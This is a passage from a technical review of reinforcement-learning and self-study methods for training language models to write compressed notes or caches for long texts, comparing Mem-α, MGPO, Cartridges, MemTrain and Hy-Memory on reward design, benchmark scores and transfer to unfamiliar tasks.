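|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Coarse | −0.108 | +0.185 | +0.077 |
| PubMed | −0.144 | +0.143 | about 0 |
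| NLU | −0.482 | +0.187 | −0.295 |

Dropping the TREC-Coarse examples increased the total reward, and dropping the PubMed examples made no difference to it. On NLU, the writer lost far more reward than it gained, so the length penalty alone can't explain its behavior. Failed memory operations could change these totals, because valid calls have a weight of 1 and long notes need more calls, but the paper doesn't report how often operations failed.

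More likely, the writer learned to state the classification rules and skip the examples on all three datasets. The datasets look alike, and 141 of the 190 classification texts in training have only five or six labels. The writer's instructions also suggest using the core paragraph for "classification rules summarized from the classification examples". The notes on TREC-Coarse and PubMed averaged 400 tokens at β = 0.2, short enough to fit entirely in that paragraph, which the reader always sees. This approach would do well on those two datasets and badly on NLU, where a short paragraph can't explain 68 labels. This is an inference, because Wang and colleagues don't print the notes from this run.

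On longer texts, with β = 0.2, the score on the MemoryAgentBench version of TREC-Coarse rose from 0.710 to 0.810 while the notes shrank from 120,000 tokens to 3,000. On Banking77, the score fell from 0.700 to 0.020, which is close to random guessing among its 77 labels.

In *Fine-Mem*, Ma and colleagues trained on the same data as Mem-α with a compression reward, but added five questions about each chunk, which the reader had to answer from the notes as soon as the writer had processed the chunk. Raising the compression weight from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered their average classification score only from 0.676 to 0.661. On MemoryAgentBench, the classification score barely changed, but the factual retrieval score fell from 0.677 to 0.581.

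The extra questions directly rewarded the writer for keeping each chunk's content, but something else may have prevented the collapse. In a run without them, at a compression weight of 0.05, the classification score was still 0.662. Their formula divides the answer reward among the writing steps but applies the compression reward in full at every step, so on a text with ten chunks this weight is comparable to 0.5 in Mem-α. Their memory has no core paragraph, and their instructions don't mention classification rules. If those two differences were decisive, Mem-α's writer dropped the examples largely because its designers had provided a substitute for them.

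The results at β = 0.4 are hard to explain simply. Doubling the penalty from 0.2 should shorten the notes further, but the NLU notes grew from 800 tokens to 1,400, and the score recovered from 0.176 to 0.405. Banking77 recovered to 0.380 with only 1,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance may explain much of the difference between the two settings, and the low NLU score at 0.2 could be bad luck. The shortening is more reliable, since at both settings the notes for all three classification tasks were at most 1,400 tokens, while those for SQuAD and HotpotQA stayed above 7,500.

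### Longer texts and new labels

Wang and colleagues describe MemoryAgentBench as a test outside the training distribution. Its texts are longer, at 124,000 to 474,000 tokens compared with at most 30,000 in training, but its tasks are mostly similar to those in training. The table compares Mem-α at the standard setting with two baselines that use the same Qwen3-32B reader. One baseline gives the reader the last 32,000 tokens of the text, and the other gives it the two chunks that best match the question.

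| Test | What is new | Last 32,000 tokens | Two best chunks | Mem-α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, single document | Length | 0.280 | 0.690 | 0.740 |
| Questions, several documents | Length | 0.270 | 0.450 | 0.680 |
| LongMemEval | Length | 0.292 | 0.581 | 0.520 |
| TREC-Coarse, 6 labels | Length | 0.640 | 0.690 | 0.710 |
| NLU, 68 labels | Length | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.710 |
| TREC-Fine, 50 labels | Length, finer labels | 0.340 | 0.210 | 0.410 |
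| CLINC150, 151 labels | Length, subject, labels | 0.860 | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| Banking77, 77 labels | Length, subject, labels | 0.770 | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| Summaries | Length, whole novels | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.129 |

The TREC-Coarse and NLU tests are closer to the training data than the table shows, because Wang and colleagues made the training texts for both by cutting up MemoryAgentBench's own material. CLINC150 and Banking77 are the best tests of new content, and on both Mem-α does worse than a model that reads only about the last quarter of the examples. It also scores below keyword search on Banking77 and below at least one baseline on LongMemEval and NLU. Each classification test consists of one long text with 100 questions, so one poor set of notes can determine the whole score.

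Mem-α still has the highest average of the three, 0.592. The paper reports an average of 0.502 for keyword search, but the nine scores in its table average 0.532, so Mem-α's lead over keyword search is 0.060 instead of 0.090. Ma and colleagues' untrained model with a single list outscored the trained Mem-α on the same benchmark, with 0.615.

Wang and colleagues left out the MemoryAgentBench tasks that would have been a harder test of reuse. In these tasks, which Hu and colleagues built for the same kind of agent, the agent recommends films after reading thousands of turns of conversation about them, picks the next event in a novel, and reasons about detective stories.

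In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) later tested the released Mem-α writer on other conversations. On ConvoMem, with conversations of up to about 520,000 tokens, it scored 7.1%, compared with 51.1% for an ordinary search of the original text. On LoCoMo, the scores were 40.9% and 54.0%. Mem-α was slightly ahead on Multi-Session Chat, 56.8% to 54.6%. They replaced the 32-billion-parameter reader with a 4-billion-parameter one and limited each session to 16,000 tokens, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the notes lacked the answers.

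### Averaging the reward over many questions

*Learning to Remember* trains a single 4-billion-parameter model to write the notes and to answer from them. For each text, the model makes 16 attempts at taking notes before it sees any question, then answers the same set of questions from each attempt's notes. Every writing session in an attempt earns

reward = average answer score over the questions + 0.5 × share of valid tool calls.

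There is no charge for length. When answering, the model can search the original text as well as its notes.

Averaging over several questions makes the comparison between attempts more reliable. Suppose a text has ten possible questions. One set of notes answers eight of them and another answers five, with four in common. If one question is picked at random, the better notes score higher four times in ten, the worse notes score higher once, and the two tie the other five times. Asking all ten always ranks them correctly. It also rewards notes for covering several facts, so fewer groups of attempts end in a tie, which gives the writer nothing to learn from.

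However, averaging doesn't change which notes score best in the long run, because a single random question has the same expected score as the average of all ten. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Mem-α already scores one memory on several questions. Its NLU notes still collapsed, even though each text had 100 questions. Adding more questions of the same kind measures the notes more precisely, but only for the same narrow set of needs.

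None of the paper's experiments varies the number of questions per text, so they provide little evidence about the effect of averaging itself. In the training data for the general-purpose model, about 93% of the texts, mainly from HotpotQA, have only one question, and the other 7% have ten each.

That model averaged 75.9% over 13 tests, compared with 63.0% for Mem-α, and scored 87% on Banking77 and 91% on CLINC150, neither of which was in its training data. Much of its performance comes from access to the original text. When Zhang and colleagues stopped it from searching that text, its average dropped to 57.7%, below Mem-α's. A version that searched the text but took no notes scored 62.6%. The notes therefore helped, but the model seems to have learned to depend on both notes and search.

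The better evidence of transfer comes from Ledger-QA, a set of artificial conversations in which a user reports expenses over many days and later asks for totals. None of the general-purpose model's training tasks involved keeping accounts, but training on them still raised its Ledger-QA score from 30.5% to 38.2%. Training on Ledger-QA itself raised the score to 53.0%. Both the note-taking and the answering changed, so the gain can't be attributed to the notes alone.

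Even the specialized model often failed when writing its notes. Zhang and colleagues examined 57 of its wrong answers about 50-session histories and traced 37 to the notes. In one case, it recorded the sum of two shopping expenses, 145.50 and 25.99, as 166.49 instead of 171.49. The model then gave the wrong total for later questions about that period, even when it found the right entry.

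## Memory Gain Policy Optimization: from scientific papers to privacy policies

Few of the experiments so far test the same note-writer, before and after training, on unfamiliar documents with unfamiliar things to record. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026) did this in *Learning What to Remember*. They trained a writer on machine-learning papers and then used it, unchanged, on website privacy policies. It did slightly better on the policies than the untrained model, so training on a fixed set of requests does not always make a writer worse at other jobs.

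### A reward for extracting entities and relations

The training task is information extraction: listing certain types of things that a document mentions and how they are linked. The papers come from *SciREX* (Jain, van Zuylen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 438 articles annotated with their methods, tasks, metrics and datasets, and with which of these belong together in a reported result. The reward therefore depends on extracting the same types of information from every paper.

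The writer, a Qwen3-8B model, reads a paper in chunks of 1,024 tokens. After each chunk, it replaces its notes with new ones of at most 256 tokens. The reader, a frozen Qwen3-14B, lists the entities and relations. It always gets the current chunk along with the notes, so the notes only need to supply what that chunk lacks. The writer also gets a description of the extraction task.

The reward closely approximates F1 over the whole paper. Let f be the reader's F1 without notes, and let D be twice the number of correct items plus the numbers of false and missed items. Finding one more correct item adds (2 − f)/D to the reward, and reporting one more false item subtracts f/D. When f is 0.4, one more correct item offsets four more false ones. Entities and relations count equally, and the reward does not penalize length.

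### The memory gain of a rewrite

After a few chunks, most of what makes the notes useful was usually there before the latest rewrite. Rewarding a rewrite with the reader's score therefore gives it credit for earlier work. Memory Gain Policy Optimization (MGPO), Tang and colleagues' training method, instead tests the old and new notes on the same chunks with the same reader. If F(t, j) is the reader's score on chunk j with the notes written after chunk t, and the paper has N chunks, then

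memory gain of rewrite t = Σ [ F(t, j) − F(t−1, j) ], over all chunks j from t to N.

The sum includes later chunks because a note may not become useful until then. Suppose a paper names its dataset in chunk 1, describes its training procedure in chunk 2 and gives its results in chunk 3. Here are some invented scores for the reader.

| Notes | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
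| After chunk 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| After chunk 2 | | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After chunk 3 | | | 0.4 |

The first rewrite records the dataset's name. This doesn't help on chunk 1, where the reader can already see it, but it adds 0.2 on chunk 2 and 0.4 on chunk 3, for a gain of 0.6. The second rewrite adds details of the training procedure, which help on chunk 2 (+0.1) but confuse the reader on chunk 3 (−0.2), for a gain of −0.1. The third rewrite has a gain of 0.1.

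Each rewrite also affects the ones after it, so MGPO trains it on its own gain plus all later gains, which gives 0.6, 0 and 0.1. A more common method would add up the reader's scores from that point on, which gives 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The second rewrite's 0.9 is misleading because the old notes would have scored 0.9 on chunks 2 and 3 without it. MGPO subtracts this amount.

The subtraction doesn't change what training aims for. The inherited amount, Φ, depends only on the old notes, so it is the same whichever new notes m the writer produces. Its average contribution to the gradient is

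Σₘ P(m) × ∇log P(m) × Φ = Φ × ∇ Σₘ P(m) = Φ × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible notes always add up to 1. In the actual updates, clipping and rescaling make this equality approximate. Memory gain therefore gives the writer no reason to keep facts that the extraction task doesn't need. What it can do is reduce noise. With the untrained writer, the subtraction lowered the variance of the gradient by about 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 43%.

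Tang and colleagues also trained writers on the plain sum of scores, on each rewrite's effect on its own chunk, and on the final score for the whole paper. Only training on the full memory gain consistently produced higher scores than a reader without notes achieved, for both entities and relations. Reducing noise may matter more than usual here, since training consisted of a single pass through a few hundred papers.

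### Shorter notes without a length penalty

On SciREX, the reader scored lower with the untrained writer's notes than with no notes, and higher with the trained writer's notes. Entity F1 was 40.0 without notes, 37.8 with the untrained writer's and 51.3 with the trained writer's. The relation scores, in the same order, were 18.0, 15.5 and 26.5. Training also shortened the notes from an average of 202 tokens to 43.

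A likely reason for the shorter notes is that irrelevant ones led the reader to report false items. Training raised the precision of entity extraction from 27.8 to 44.2, while recall rose only from about 59 to 61. The token limit can't be the reason, because the trained writer used only about a sixth of its budget. Extra text did harm even when there was room for it, unlike the extra fact in the contract example, so the reward favoured dropping it.

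One test paper introduces OHEM, a method for training object detectors. After the first chunk, the trained writer recorded the method, the task, the metric and the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, and left these notes unchanged for the next three chunks. The fourth chunk mentions OHEM and the software framework Caffe, but not the dataset. The reader correctly linked OHEM to the dataset when it had the notes, but reported two false relations involving Caffe when it didn't.

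### The same writer on privacy policies

The privacy policies come from AIPAN-10K, a collection that Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoding the Legalese*, which shares some authors with the MGPO paper. The reader has to find the types of data a company collects, its purposes, the recipients, how it handles the data and what rights users have, and link each type of data to the practices that apply to it. The 50 test policies average 15,375 tokens, 28 entities and 66 relations, compared with 6,947 tokens, 5 entities and 9 relations for the SciREX test papers.

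For comparison, Tang and colleagues also trained MemAgent and HiMPO on SciREX. Yan, Shen and colleagues introduced HiMPO for search and question answering (*HiMPO*, 2026). It also compares each set of notes with the previous one, but it measures how much the new notes raise the probability of the correct final answer and adds this to an outcome reward. The table gives F1 scores, all with the same frozen Qwen3-14B reader. The entity scores of 28 and 23 are calculated from the published precision and recall.

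| Writer | SciREX: tokens of notes | Entities | Relations | Policies: tokens of notes | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 202 | 37.8 | 15.5 | 241 | 38.4 | 21.3 |
| MGPO | 43 | 51.3 | 26.5 | 168 | 39.2 | 22.9 |
| MemAgent | 64 | 50.9 | 24.9 | 202 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HiMPO | 256 | 37.7 | 15.0 | 256 | 23 | 1.4 |

MGPO's training did no visible harm on the privacy policies, but it helped little. It raised F1 by 0.8 points on entities and 1.6 on relations, compared with 13.5 and 11.0 on SciREX. Repeated evaluations of the trained writer on SciREX had standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.3 points, so at least the entity gain could be due to chance.

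The trained writer produced almost four times as many tokens of notes for a policy as for a paper, so it adjusted to documents with far more to extract rather than simply learning to be brief. Its notes were still 30% shorter than the untrained writer's, so this was not the equal-length test proposed for the contract. The shorter length could have helped or hurt the trained writer, since the untrained writer's extra text was harmful on SciREX.

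The entity score is also a weak test of the notes. Tang and colleagues gave the reader the exact boundaries of each mention in a policy, so it only had to group and link them. Entity recall was 86.6 with the untrained writer's notes and 85.9 with the trained writer's. It was 86.8 with Mem0 and also with LightRAG, a retrieval system that needs no training. The reader may have found most of these entities in the chunks themselves, in which case a writer could lose a good deal of useful content without lowering the score much. There is no result for the policies without notes to confirm this.

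Relations are a better test, although GPT-5.1 produced the labels and some are debatable. A person who labelled a sample without seeing GPT-5.1's choices agreed with it on the purpose of data collection in 74% of cases. Agreement was also 74% on whether a practice applied to all the data a company collects, which determines many of the relations.

### Why MemAgent did so badly on the policies

HiMPO's failure is weak evidence about overfitting, because with this reader its notes were no better than the untrained writer's even on SciREX. MemAgent's results are more informative, because it nearly matched MGPO on SciREX with notes almost as short, but its relation score on the privacy policies was about a tenth of the untrained writer's.

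Tang and colleagues attribute the low scores of both systems partly to repetitive output and to format errors, which cause an extraction to be counted as empty. Replacing MemAgent's own trained reader with the shared reader removes any format errors the trained reader made. This raised the entity score from about 21 to 28 but lowered the relation score from 4.4 to 2.2. Facts missing from the notes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a reader that still has each chunk should find some relations even with empty notes. Repetitive notes that disrupted the reader's output would fit the scores better.

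Another result suggests that SciREX training can damage extraction without affecting what is kept in notes. R1-RE, a model trained to extract from the full paper without notes, scored 50.6 on SciREX entities and only 7.9 on the policies.

MGPO may have avoided such a failure because its reader stayed frozen, or because its reward gave feedback on individual chunks. Its training was also light, with one pass through the papers and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that much of the earlier behaviour would survive such training. Tang and colleagues trained a version of MGPO in which the writer and reader learned together. It scored 44.9 on SciREX entities and 20.1 on relations, but they didn't run it on the policies, which could have helped to separate these explanations. There are also no results for an untrained version of MemAgent's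 setup, so we don't know how much damage the training did.

### Six readers and BABILong

Tang and colleagues gave the trained writer's notes on SciREX papers to six readers from four model families. Only Qwen3-14B had taken part in training.

| Reader | Entities, no notes | Entities, with notes | Relations, no notes | Relations, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 44.5 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
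| Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 51.3 | 18.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 50.7 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5 | 41.5 | 12.9 | 18.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 39.3 | 42.0 | 17.1 | 19.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 38.3 | 46.6 | 15.2 | 23.7 |

Every reader improved, so the notes don't depend on a code that only the writer's training partner can read. The gains vary a lot, from 2.7 points on entities for Mistral Nemo to 11.3 for Qwen3-14B. The table compares trained notes with no notes, so for five of the readers it doesn't show how much better trained notes are than untrained ones.

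The other new task is question answering. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) hides simple statements such as "Mary traveled to the office" among passages from books and pairs the text with a question such as "Where is Mary?" Tang and colleagues used questions that need one, two or three facts, and questions about relations between two or three things. The texts ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 100 questions for each task and length. The writer received the question before the text, as in MemAgent, and the reader answered from the final notes alone.

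The trained writer beat the untrained one on the three-fact questions and, at several lengths, on questions about relations between three things. Tang and colleagues claim no general improvement on the other tasks, and they plot the accuracies without giving the numbers. The trained writer also beat MemAgent and HiMPO in most settings. The gain on three-fact questions makes sense, because the notes must keep early facts until the later ones arrive, and memory gain rewards notes that help with later chunks. But with 100 questions per setting, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

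### How different the new tasks are

Moving from papers to privacy policies changes the subject, the vocabulary and the types of entity, but the task stays much the same. The reader still lists typed entities and the pairs that belong together, in nearly the same format, and the writer is told the new types before it starts reading. BABILong differs more from the training task, but there too the writer is told what the reader will need. These experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that training on one fixed set of requests must make a writer bad at handling others. They don't test how well existing notes serve a purpose the writer wasn't told about when it wrote them.

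The notes on OHEM suggest what could go wrong. The opening chunk reports that the method scored 78.9% and 76.3% mAP, a measure of detection accuracy, on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012. The notes omit both figures and the 2012 dataset. They had room for them, since six of the ten entries only repeat the other four in pairs. The database behind SciREX records a score for every result, but Jain and colleagues left the scores out of the extraction task, so the writer wasn't rewarded for keeping them. Someone with only these notes couldn't tell how well OHEM worked. The untrained writer might have omitted the figures too, since the task description doesn't ask for them. Tang and colleagues don't print its notes on this paper, so we can't check.

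## Cartridges, MemTrain and Hy-Memory: training for questions not yet known

A developer can't train a compressed context on the future questions it is meant to serve. The developer can instead generate a wide range of questions and hope that the future ones resemble them. Cartridges trains on conversations that a model writes about a text, MemTrain hides words in Wikipedia articles, and Hy-Memory tests its notes for common mistakes.

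### A cache trained on conversations

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a small KV cache, called a cartridge, for one body of text, such as a set of medical records. The model later loads the cartridge in place of the text. The cartridge starts as the ordinary cache for the opening of the text, and gradient descent then adjusts its keys and values while the model's weights stay frozen.

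The simplest training task is to predict the text itself, token by token. A cartridge trained this way memorized a company's annual report almost perfectly using 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model answered most kinds of question about the report poorly. KVzip also relies on reproducing the text, yet its caches answer questions well. It only selects entries that the model has already computed, whereas gradient descent can produce a cartridge that is useful for little besides reciting the text.

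Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore train on synthetic conversations, a method they call self-study:

1. They take a random chunk of the text, usually 512 to 4,096 tokens long.
2. The model reads the chunk and a "seed prompt", and writes an opening message.
3. The same model, still with the chunk in view but without the seed prompt, writes a reply.
4. The cartridge trains on the conversation without the chunk.

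The five types of seed prompt produce different kinds of message. Structuring prompts produce instructions for a model to put information into a format such as JSON, with exact dates, names and numbers. Summarization prompts produce requests to summarize a particular section, question prompts produce tests of knowledge, and use-case prompts produce practical tasks that someone could attempt with the information. The fifth type produces creative requests. The prompts don't mention subjects such as medicine or finance because the same ones are used for every text.

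The loss compares the model's predictions with the chunk in view to its predictions with the cartridge:

loss = Σ KL( P(next token | chunk, conversation so far) ‖ P(next token | cartridge, conversation so far) ),

summed over every token of every conversation. KL divergence measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and it is zero when they match. Suppose the conversation has reached "The liability cap is", and the model with the chunk gives the right figure a probability of 0.9. If the model with the cartridge gives it 0.3, the divergence, counting all other tokens together, is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. Training pushes the cartridge to close that gap.

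This loss trains the model to match what it would have predicted with the chunk in its context, mistakes included. There is no reference answer, so correct answers aren't rewarded as such. The loss provides a detailed signal at every token. With the same conversations, it beat ordinary next-token prediction by 3.7 points on LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about fictional patients.

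### From annual reports to Kalamang

To test a range of requests, Eyuboglu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions about the chip maker AMD's annual report for 2022. There were eight types:

- recalling a single fact
- combining a fact from the report with outside knowledge
- linking facts from distant sections
- summarizing or listing
- describing the report's structure
- responding to an odd request, such as writing a poem
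- counting, for example how often a word appears
- calculating with the report's figures

According to the paper, cartridges trained with self-study matched the full text on many of these question types while using far less memory. Several types resemble the seed prompts, so the cartridge had already been trained on similar questions. Questions that link distant sections are a better test, because each training conversation covers only one chunk.

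Translation is further from ordinary question answering. MTOB, a translation benchmark, supplies a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, and asks for translations into English. The full book has 484,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 that Llama 3.1 8B can read at once. With a cartridge trained on the whole book, the model performed as well as it did when given a hand-made 60,000-token selection. The seed prompts never mention translation, but a model asked for practical uses of a grammar book will presumably suggest some translation tasks.

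The variety of prompts mattered most on the harder tasks. Using all five types instead of one general prompt raised the translation score, which is based on matching character sequences, from 24.1 to 32.0. It added about 5 points on LongHealth and made no difference on QASPER, a set of mostly factual questions about research papers. This is good evidence for training on a wider range of questions, because the texts and the method stayed the same.

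Training one cartridge by self-study for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 accelerators, so self-study makes sense only for a text that many people will ask about.

### Financial tables and unrelated questions

In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) found that the question-writing model wrote questions about the commentary in financial reports but neglected the figures in tables. It also wrote too few questions about longer documents. They switched to a larger model, had it write 20 questions at a time on different facts, and sampled longer documents more often.

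They then trained a separate cartridge for each document. The table gives the model's scores when it loads the right cartridge. The last two rows use benchmarks of technical support questions and of calculations from company reports.

| Test | No document | Full document | 2× | 10× | 20× | 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| TechQA | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
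| FinQA | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 50.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

Compression hardly affects the technical support questions but ruins the financial calculations. A financial report contains many unrelated numbers, and a calculation fails if any number it uses is wrong. Ten cache positions can't hold dozens of exact figures, even if better questions direct the cartridge to the tables. Document length doesn't explain the difference, because the two collections have similar averages, about 1,500 and 1,000 tokens.

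Cartridges can also fail under conditions that training didn't include. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained cartridges and found that the model could answer questions about both texts. Hardalov and colleagues tried joining the cartridges of 20 patients. Accuracy fell from 73.6% with only the right patient's cartridge loaded to 26.0% with all 20, which is worse than with no records at all. When they added other patients' cartridges to a quarter of the training examples, accuracy with all 20 loaded rose to 77.8%.

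In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) kept a cartridge loaded while asking questions unrelated to its text. They tested general knowledge and the following of formatting instructions, and used a judge model to flag answers that invented a quotation from the document or wrongly cited it as the source. Cartridges worsened all of these results more than the full document did, although they gave much better answers about the document than caches pruned by methods such as SnapKV. The pruned caches interfered less, probably because they consist of the model's own keys and values. With a cartridge loaded, the model also tended to answer questions about the document even when the document didn't contain the answer.

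Self-study explains these failures, since every training conversation is about the document and nothing in the loss rewards ignoring it. Longer training didn't help. Laguna and colleagues mixed general requests into the training data, using the model's ordinary behaviour without any document as the target. Replacing 1% of the training signal this way substantially reduced the damage, and replacing 5% did so with little or no loss of accuracy on questions about the document. Larger shares did lower that accuracy, which is the trade-off between breadth and accuracy described earlier.

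The other remedy leaves the cartridge unchanged and adds a router. The router compares each new question with the self-study questions and loads the cartridge only if the ten most similar ones are close enough. It accepted more than 90% of relevant questions and rejected more than 90% of irrelevant ones.

### Hidden entities in Wikipedia

A cartridge must be trained separately for each text. In *MemTrain*, Li and colleagues instead train a model to take notes on any text, and the training needs no human-written questions.

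Li and colleagues start with one Wikipedia passage, add 29 related passages and 120 random ones, and shuffle them into a document of 24,000 to 40,000 tokens. A standard language tool finds the entities in the first passage, such as names, places and numbers. They choose one and replace it with a mask everywhere in the document. The writer then takes notes on the document chunk by chunk, as MemAgent does, but the question is always which entity the mask stands for.

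The fixed question contains no information about the subject, so the writer can't predict which facts will help identify the entity until the mask appears. After that, it can search for those facts and ignore everything else.

A second task, intermediate recall, discourages that. Li and colleagues stop at a random point, take the current notes, and pick a random earlier chunk. They hide a different entity in that chunk and ask the model to restore it using the notes. The writer can't predict which chunk or entity they will choose, so training favors notes that keep more than the main question needs.

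For each document, the writer makes eight attempts at taking notes, and the model then tries the recall task eight times with each attempt's notes. The reward for an attempt is

reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × share of recall tries that succeed.

Notes that lead to the right final answer but help with only two of the eight recall tries earn a reward of 1.125, while notes that lead to a wrong final answer but help with six earn 0.375. The recall tries also earn their own rewards, which teach the model to use notes as well as write them. Each attempt gets a different recall question, so some attempts score higher because their question was easier. These differences should average out over many documents, but they make the reward signal noisier.

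Li and colleagues then trained the model further with MemAgent's method on HotpotQA and compared it with a model that had only the MemAgent training. The table gives accuracy averaged over documents from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens long.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 65.14 | 55.86 |
| MemTrain, then MemAgent | 70.31 | 73.53 |
| MemTrain without intermediate recall, then MemAgent | 63.28 | not reported |

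Without intermediate recall, the extra training did not help, and the 4B model scored slightly lower than with MemAgent's training alone. The benefit came from testing the notes on facts that the model had no particular basis for predicting it would need. More practice at finding one hidden entity doesn't seem to be enough.

In another variant, the model still practised the recall task, but success no longer counted towards the reward for the notes. This variant did better than the version without the recall task on documents of up to 56,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Practising recall from notes is apparently a poor substitute for rewarding the model when the notes it writes prove useful.

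### How much of MemTrain's gain is new

The 7B model's gain of almost 18 points was measured against a weak comparison model. Even with MemTrain, Li and colleagues' 7B model scored 70.3% at 112,000 tokens, compared with 79.7% for Yu and colleagues' 7B MemAgent, which had trained with much larger batches. Some of the gain may therefore make up for lighter training. Li and colleagues' 4B experiment is more convincing because they gave the comparison model another 300 training steps, the same number that MemTrain had used. At its best point, the comparison model was still 2.64 points behind, about half the original gap.

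MemTrain also helped on a different task, in which an agent searches for information over several turns and keeps notes on what it finds. Training with MemTrain first raised average accuracy on seven question sets from 21.5% to 32.1% for the 4B model and from 23.9% to 32.4% for the 7B model. Li and colleagues also trained the models on the search task itself, both with and without MemTrain first. The result therefore shows that MemTrain is a better starting point for that training, but not that its note-taking transfers without it.

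Every final test uses short-answer questions that the writer has already seen. On the film question about *Big Stone Gap*, the version with MemTrain kept a fact before its relevance was clear, as reuse requires. But Li and colleagues never tested finished notes on a second question or on a task such as summarization.

The training also hides only entities, which are one kind of fact. Suppose a contract says that the supplier isn't liable for delays unless the customer complains within 30 days. The tool that finds entities can select "30 days", but it will never select "isn't" or "unless". The recall task shows the model the rest of the chunk, so the notes only have to supply the hidden entity. A list of names and numbers could earn much of the reward without recording how they are connected.

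### Probes for common failures

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, argues that memory benchmarks contain too few questions to train on. A long conversation may contain hundreds of useful facts, but a benchmark asks only a handful of questions about it, so most of what the writer stores has no effect on its reward. When an answer is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the writer left the fact out, worded it badly or kept an outdated version, or whether the search or the reader failed.

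They generate many more questions and aim them at specific failures. A language model reads about ten turns of conversation at a time and writes short tests, called probes, on what is new in them. Some probes ask for exact names, numbers or file paths. Others check for a reversed negation, a minor detail lost beside the main topic, a lasting fact missed in a casual remark, or a change recorded without the old state. Another type catches notes that record that a subject came up but not what anyone said about it.

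Trap probes test for the opposite mistake. They ask about something that doesn't belong in long-term memory, such as the assistant's routine encouragement, and the correct answer is that the notes have no record of it.

A second set of questions covers facts spread over several chunks. For each question, the judge receives a list of the facts each chunk contributed and scores how well the answer recovers them. If an answer gets a project's deadline right but its manager's name wrong, only the chunk that contained the deadline gets credit.

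The score for the notes written on chunk t is

score(t) = probes(t) + 2 × cross-chunk(t) − 0.3 × growth(t).

The first two terms are averages between 0 and 1. The growth penalty depends on how many tokens the notes gained relative to the length of the chunk. Each memory framework has one threshold below which growth is free and another at which the full penalty applies. If x is the position between the two, from 0 to 1, then

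growth = (e³ˣ − 1) / (e³ − 1),

which is only 0.18 halfway between the thresholds but 1 at the upper one.

Suppose a chunk has three ordinary probes and a trap, and its cross-chunk score is 0.5. A selective writer that answers two of the three probes correctly, avoids the trap and is halfway between the thresholds scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.05 = 1.70. A writer that stores everything answers all three probes correctly but fails the trap and receives the full penalty, so it scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.30 = 1.45. Without the trap, the selective writer would score 1.61 and the writer that stores everything would score 1.70.

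Traps can therefore be decisive, but they are scarce. The final data contain 164,576 ordinary probes and 8,599 traps for 57,616 chunks. Each chunk has at most one trap, so about 85% have none, rising to nearly 97% in the coding conversations. For chunks without a trap, the growth penalty has to be the main deterrent to clutter.

### Separate credit and hidden answers

The writer makes eight attempts at each stretch of up to five chunks. GRPO normally gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Fei and colleagues instead compare the eight attempts separately at each chunk, so one attempt can get a positive advantage for its notes on the second chunk and a negative one for its notes on the fourth. The best of the eight sets of notes becomes the starting point for the next stretch, so the writer also learns to work with its own earlier mistakes.

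More frequent rewards don't by themselves widen the set of questions a memory agent is trained for. *All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also scores each of the agent's steps, but against the evidence for a question the agent already has.

Fei and colleagues keep the answers away from the parts of the system that could exploit them. The writer doesn't get any probes. A frozen reader gets only the question and the notes retrieved by search, so it can't copy the reference answer. A frozen judge gets the question, the reader's answer, the reference answer and the marking scheme, but not the notes, so it can't give credit for a fact in the notes that the reader failed to use. Only the judge of the cross-chunk questions gets the lists of facts that determine each chunk's credit.

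They also check each question by having the judge mark five invented answers, including a paraphrase of the right answer, a partly correct answer and a refusal. They keep the question only if the marks come out in the expected order. A separate check of the probes' structure removed about 14% of the original 478,000.

### Four memory frameworks, one held out

The writer has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. Fei and colleagues trained it inside three existing memory frameworks, Mem0, MemOS and their own Hy-Memory, each with its own format and procedure for storing notes. They first trained the writer to match a larger model's predictions on the writer's own notes, and then trained it with the reward. They used a fourth framework, EverMemOS, only for testing.

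The comparison used a fixed 20% sample of each benchmark and changed only the writer. Averaged over the four frameworks, the trained writer scored 55.5, compared with 54.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 47.7 for the base checkpoint of the same model. It led Opus 5 by 2.9 points on EverMemOS and by at most 0.02 points on two other frameworks, which the authors rightly call parity.

The comparison with the base checkpoint says more about training. The table gives the change in score, calculated from the published results.

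| Test | Mem0 | Hy-Memory | MemOS | EverMemOS (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | +9.5 | +6.9 | +4.6 | +8.8 |
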